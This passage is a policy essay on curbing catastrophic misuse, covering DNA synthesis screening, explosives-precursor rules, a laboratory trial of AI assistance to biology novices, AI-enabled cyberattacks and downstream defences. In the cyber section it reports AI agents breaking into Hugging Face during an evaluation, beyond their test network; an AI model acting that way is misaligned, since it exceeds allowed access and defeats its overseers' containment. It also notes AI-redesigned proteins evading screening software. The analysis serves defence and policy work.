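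But these studies count attacks, and a mass murderer's second choice of method may kill far fewer people than the first. Suppose ten people each plan to kill 10,000 with a biological weapon, and controls force nine of them to switch to a method that kills ten. A study that counted attacks would find complete displacement, because there would still be ten, but deaths would fall from 100,000 to 10,090. Simple methods can also kill many people (a man with a lorry killed 86 in Nice in 2016), but they can't start a pandemic. By the same reasoning, a control that pushed someone from a bomb towards a pathogen could be worse than no control. Governments should therefore restrict the means of the most destructive attacks first.

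Preventing one attack from succeeding may also prevent imitations. Dugan and colleagues cite research on American hijackings between 1968 and 1972, which found that each successful hijacking for ransom led to an average of two more attempts, while failed hijackings had no such effect.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist can order DNA online by sending a company its sequence, the order of the four chemical units that carry genetic information. The company makes the molecule and posts it to her. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the industry's security checks to 2002, when scientists showed they could build a virus chemically. An attacker who can't get hold of a dangerous organism might try to order its genetic material instead, which gives the company a chance to stop him before he obtains it.

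Gammack, an executive in the business, describes how companies screen DNA orders in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Software first compares the order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the company investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Companies like his also verify their customers' identities.

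A DNA company is better placed than a chatbot provider to tell an attacker from a microbiologist working on a vaccine. It knows exactly what the customer has ordered, needs a delivery address, and can take a few days to call the customer's institute. This check delays honest scientists, but they still get their DNA. It has the same weakness as trusted access, since someone like Bruce Ivins would probably pass it.

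Coverage is incomplete because screening is largely voluntary. Many companies follow the common protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, but a company that skips the checks saves money and may win orders that others refuse. Gammack wants the law to require screening. His company would benefit from a rule that bound its cheaper rivals, but he is probably right that voluntary standards favour less careful companies.

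The sequence check can also miss threats, because software that looks for known ones is less reliable when AI has redesigned a sequence to look unfamiliar but keep its dangerous function. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned proteins had got past the screening software then in use. The team warned the software's makers before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. In this case the warning reached people who could fix the problem, though the software will need more updates as design tools improve.

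*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the goals of Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on biological security. By 2030, the foundation wants more than 80 per cent of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If that 90 per cent applied only to the companies that screen, about 72 per cent of all companies would catch a dangerous order. Someone refused by one company could still try another, so screening is much more effective if the first company to refuse him also reports him.

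Monrad and colleagues also want companies and governments to limit what they disclose, so that an attacker can't easily find out which companies might let an order through. That makes sense, since a public list of careless sellers would show attackers where to try. But limiting disclosure also makes it harder for customers and journalists to put pressure on those sellers, so regulators would have to do it.

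### What the law requires

No federal law requires screening for most American DNA orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House's science office to revise the government's screening framework within 90 days. More than a year later, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the office had done so, according to Legis1 (2026). The government has since issued a new policy, but it covers only federally funded science, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological threats. The policy does not cover someone who buys DNA with his own money, and such a person seems more likely than a federally funded scientist to be an attacker.

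| Place | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive policy on screening | Applies to federally funded science |
| United States | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill of January 2026 | None unless Congress passes it |
| European Union | Screening duties in the Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 | None until the Parliament and member states agree |
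| United Kingdom | Government screening guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary |

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would direct the commerce secretary to make DNA companies screen their orders and customers. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would also set up a place to test security tools at the government's standards institute. California's legislature has considered a similar bill, but Gammack warns that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer.

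The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in 2026 asking Congress to make every manufacturer follow the same rules and keep records, so that investigators can trace orders. The law would mostly burden another industry, so the AI companies give up little by supporting it, but they are also conceding that their own safeguards are not enough.

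An American law could influence companies abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that if companies had to screen in order to sell to American customers, many would do so without waiting for a treaty. Such a law would not influence a company that sells only in its own region.

### Explosives precursors in Europe

The European Union already has binding rules for explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that people can also use to make bombs. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars members of the public from buying the most dangerous ones above certain concentrations. A member state can license someone with a legitimate need, after considering factors such as the applicant's criminal record and whether a safer product would do. Sellers must ask business customers for identification and the intended use. Shops and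 online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Britain has its own licensing system under the Poisons Act 1972.

These rules combine means restriction with monitoring, but they monitor far fewer people than a system that scans chatbot conversations. Hardly anyone outside a trade needs these chemicals at high concentrations, so an unusual order is a better clue than an unusual question to a chatbot. The reports are useful only if somebody follows them up. More than seven months before Anders Breivik's attack, Norwegian customs officers gave the security service his name after he bought a chemical from abroad, but the service did not act on it in time.

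It is hard to estimate how many attacks the European rules have prevented, because bombings are rare, police tactics have also changed, and would-be bombers who gave up for lack of materials seldom tell anyone. The hijacking studies suggest that some of them will have turned to simpler weapons.

### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

Dangerous materials are useless to someone who lacks the skill to work with them. The best test of whether AI supplies that skill is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the Active Site study. Rodriguez and colleagues later reviewed its transcripts and found them full of wrong advice.

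The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading language models of the time, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, working with harmless materials and without human instruction.

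Four participants with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three central tasks, the study's main outcome. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The other 144 of the 153 participants failed, even though the researchers had simplified some tasks and provided a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, so that nobody had to set one up or find suppliers. For these novices, in the time they had, physical skill was a serious barrier.

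But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results favoured AI. On the task of keeping living cells healthy, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 0.7 and 2.6.

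If AI raised the success rate of whole attacks by 1.4 times, persuading about 30 per cent of would-be attackers to give up would cancel the effect. At 2.6 times, about 62 per cent would have to give up. The trial does not measure whole attacks, so these percentages are only a rough guide to what the range means.

A determined individual would also differ from the participants, who received an hourly wage, had about 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study at home. He might have two years and would care much more about the result, but he would have to find his own equipment and might have to hide his work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, which suggests that novices learn hand skills better by watching than by reading. A future AI system that watched a user's hands and corrected mistakes could therefore help in a way that these models did not.

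The trial can't settle the matter for newer models. Most participants used models from the first half of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst risk from the most advanced AI. Newer models advise more accurately, but that may not improve a novice's manual skill. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of newer models, and until somebody does, controls on materials are safer to rely on than novices' lack of skill.

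### Cyberattacks need few materials

A cyberattack needs a computer, an internet connection and some skill, and AI can now supply much of the skill. Attackers don't need to order dangerous materials, so suppliers have no orders to check. Protection depends mainly on finding and fixing security flaws in software before attackers find them.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a shortage of skilled labour once protected most potential victims. A tailored attack took an expert's time, so attackers saved it for valuable targets and sent everyone else something generic. AI agents remove this protection by making tailored attacks so cheap that they can be profitable even if most fail. Suppose one attack in 1,000 succeeds and brings in $20,000. If each attempt takes $1,000 of an expert's time, the attacker spends $1 million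 to earn that $20,000. If an AI agent makes each attempt for $10, the attacker spends only $10,000. Someone who wants to shut down hospitals doesn't need to make a profit.

Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build AI agents that can attack, to learn which flaws an attacker would exploit first. They would keep these agents inside closed, audited test networks and use what the agents discover to train tools that only defend. The closed networks are the plan's weak point. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, so developers can't assume that an agent trained to attack will stay where they put it.

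There is a case for giving defenders strong AI early even without that plan. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and whoever looks first has the advantage. A software company that runs the best model over its code before release can fix most of the flaws that a criminal with the same model would find later. Each fix also protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately. Open-weight models lag months behind closed ones, which gives defenders valuable time, and trusted access is one way to let them use it.

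### Defences downstream of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue more generally in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse should be downstream of the model, at the points where someone tries to use its output to cause harm.

In phishing, a criminal sends emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A model can't determine from a request for a persuasive email whether the user is a marketer or a criminal. An email provider has much more evidence, because it can see that a new account is sending the same message to thousands of strangers. A web browser can then block the fake site that the message links to. These defences work whichever model the criminal used, and even if he wrote the email himself.

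This argument applies especially to determined individuals, who can change supplier or remove the refusals from an open-weight model but can't choose which email filter their victims use. In biology, the same reasoning supports DNA screening, early detection of outbreaks, better ventilation and faster vaccines. If cases double every five days, an outbreak noticed 20 days earlier is a sixteenth as large when doctors start to respond. Early detection would help even against an attacker who had passed every background check. It would also help against natural diseases, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came.

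Phishing is a favourable example, though, because email companies see millions of attempts, learn from the ones that get through and improve their filters the next day. Nobody can improve defences against man-made pandemics this way. Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about frequent, limited harms, but downstream defences against a rare catastrophe have to work the first time, so they are a weaker reason to do without safeguards in the model.

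### Slow repair, shared costs and attacks without a defence

Defenders often know about a flaw long before they fix it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later a malicious program called WannaCry used that flaw to spread around the world, and it disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, but an individual could have used the same flaw. Hospitals are slow to update because a patch may stop a scanner from working, and because some equipment no longer has a supplier to patch it. AI can speed up finding flaws without doing much to speed up installing patches.

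Defences also burden everyone, including the great majority who would never harm anyone. Ten minutes of airport screening for a billion passengers takes about 19,000 years of people's time. Scientists wait longer for DNA, gardeners and hobbyists lose products they liked, and hospitals spend money on security that could have gone to nurses. Britain's switch to safer gas was unusually painless because the new gas was also cheaper. Most controls lack that advantage, so the case for each depends on how much damage the attack it prevents could do.

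Some attacks have no good defence. Bostrom's imaginary bomb made from everyday materials is the extreme case. A pathogen that spread widely before anyone felt ill would be easier to defend against, but it could still kill a great many people before a vaccine was ready. Covid-19 vaccines arrived exceptionally fast, yet nearly 11 months passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and Britain's first vaccinations outside trials.

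In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) consider what to do if AI lets small groups create very powerful weapons. They discuss civil defence, including a network that could distribute medical countermeasures quickly, as well as safeguards in AI models and stronger efforts to keep weapons from spreading. They conclude that "we have not found a satisfactory way of responding". The difficulty they describe is real, though they are arguing for more work at laboratories like their own. Generous and Cook work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

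One obstacle to stronger defences is that governments are reluctant to pay in advance for protection against something that may never happen. Suppose an attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year and would cause $10 trillion of damage, and that spending $10 billion a year on protection would halve the damage. The protection would save an average of $50 billion a year, five times its price. But there would be no attack in 99 years out of 100, and a finance minister looking for savings could easily mistake the spending for waste.
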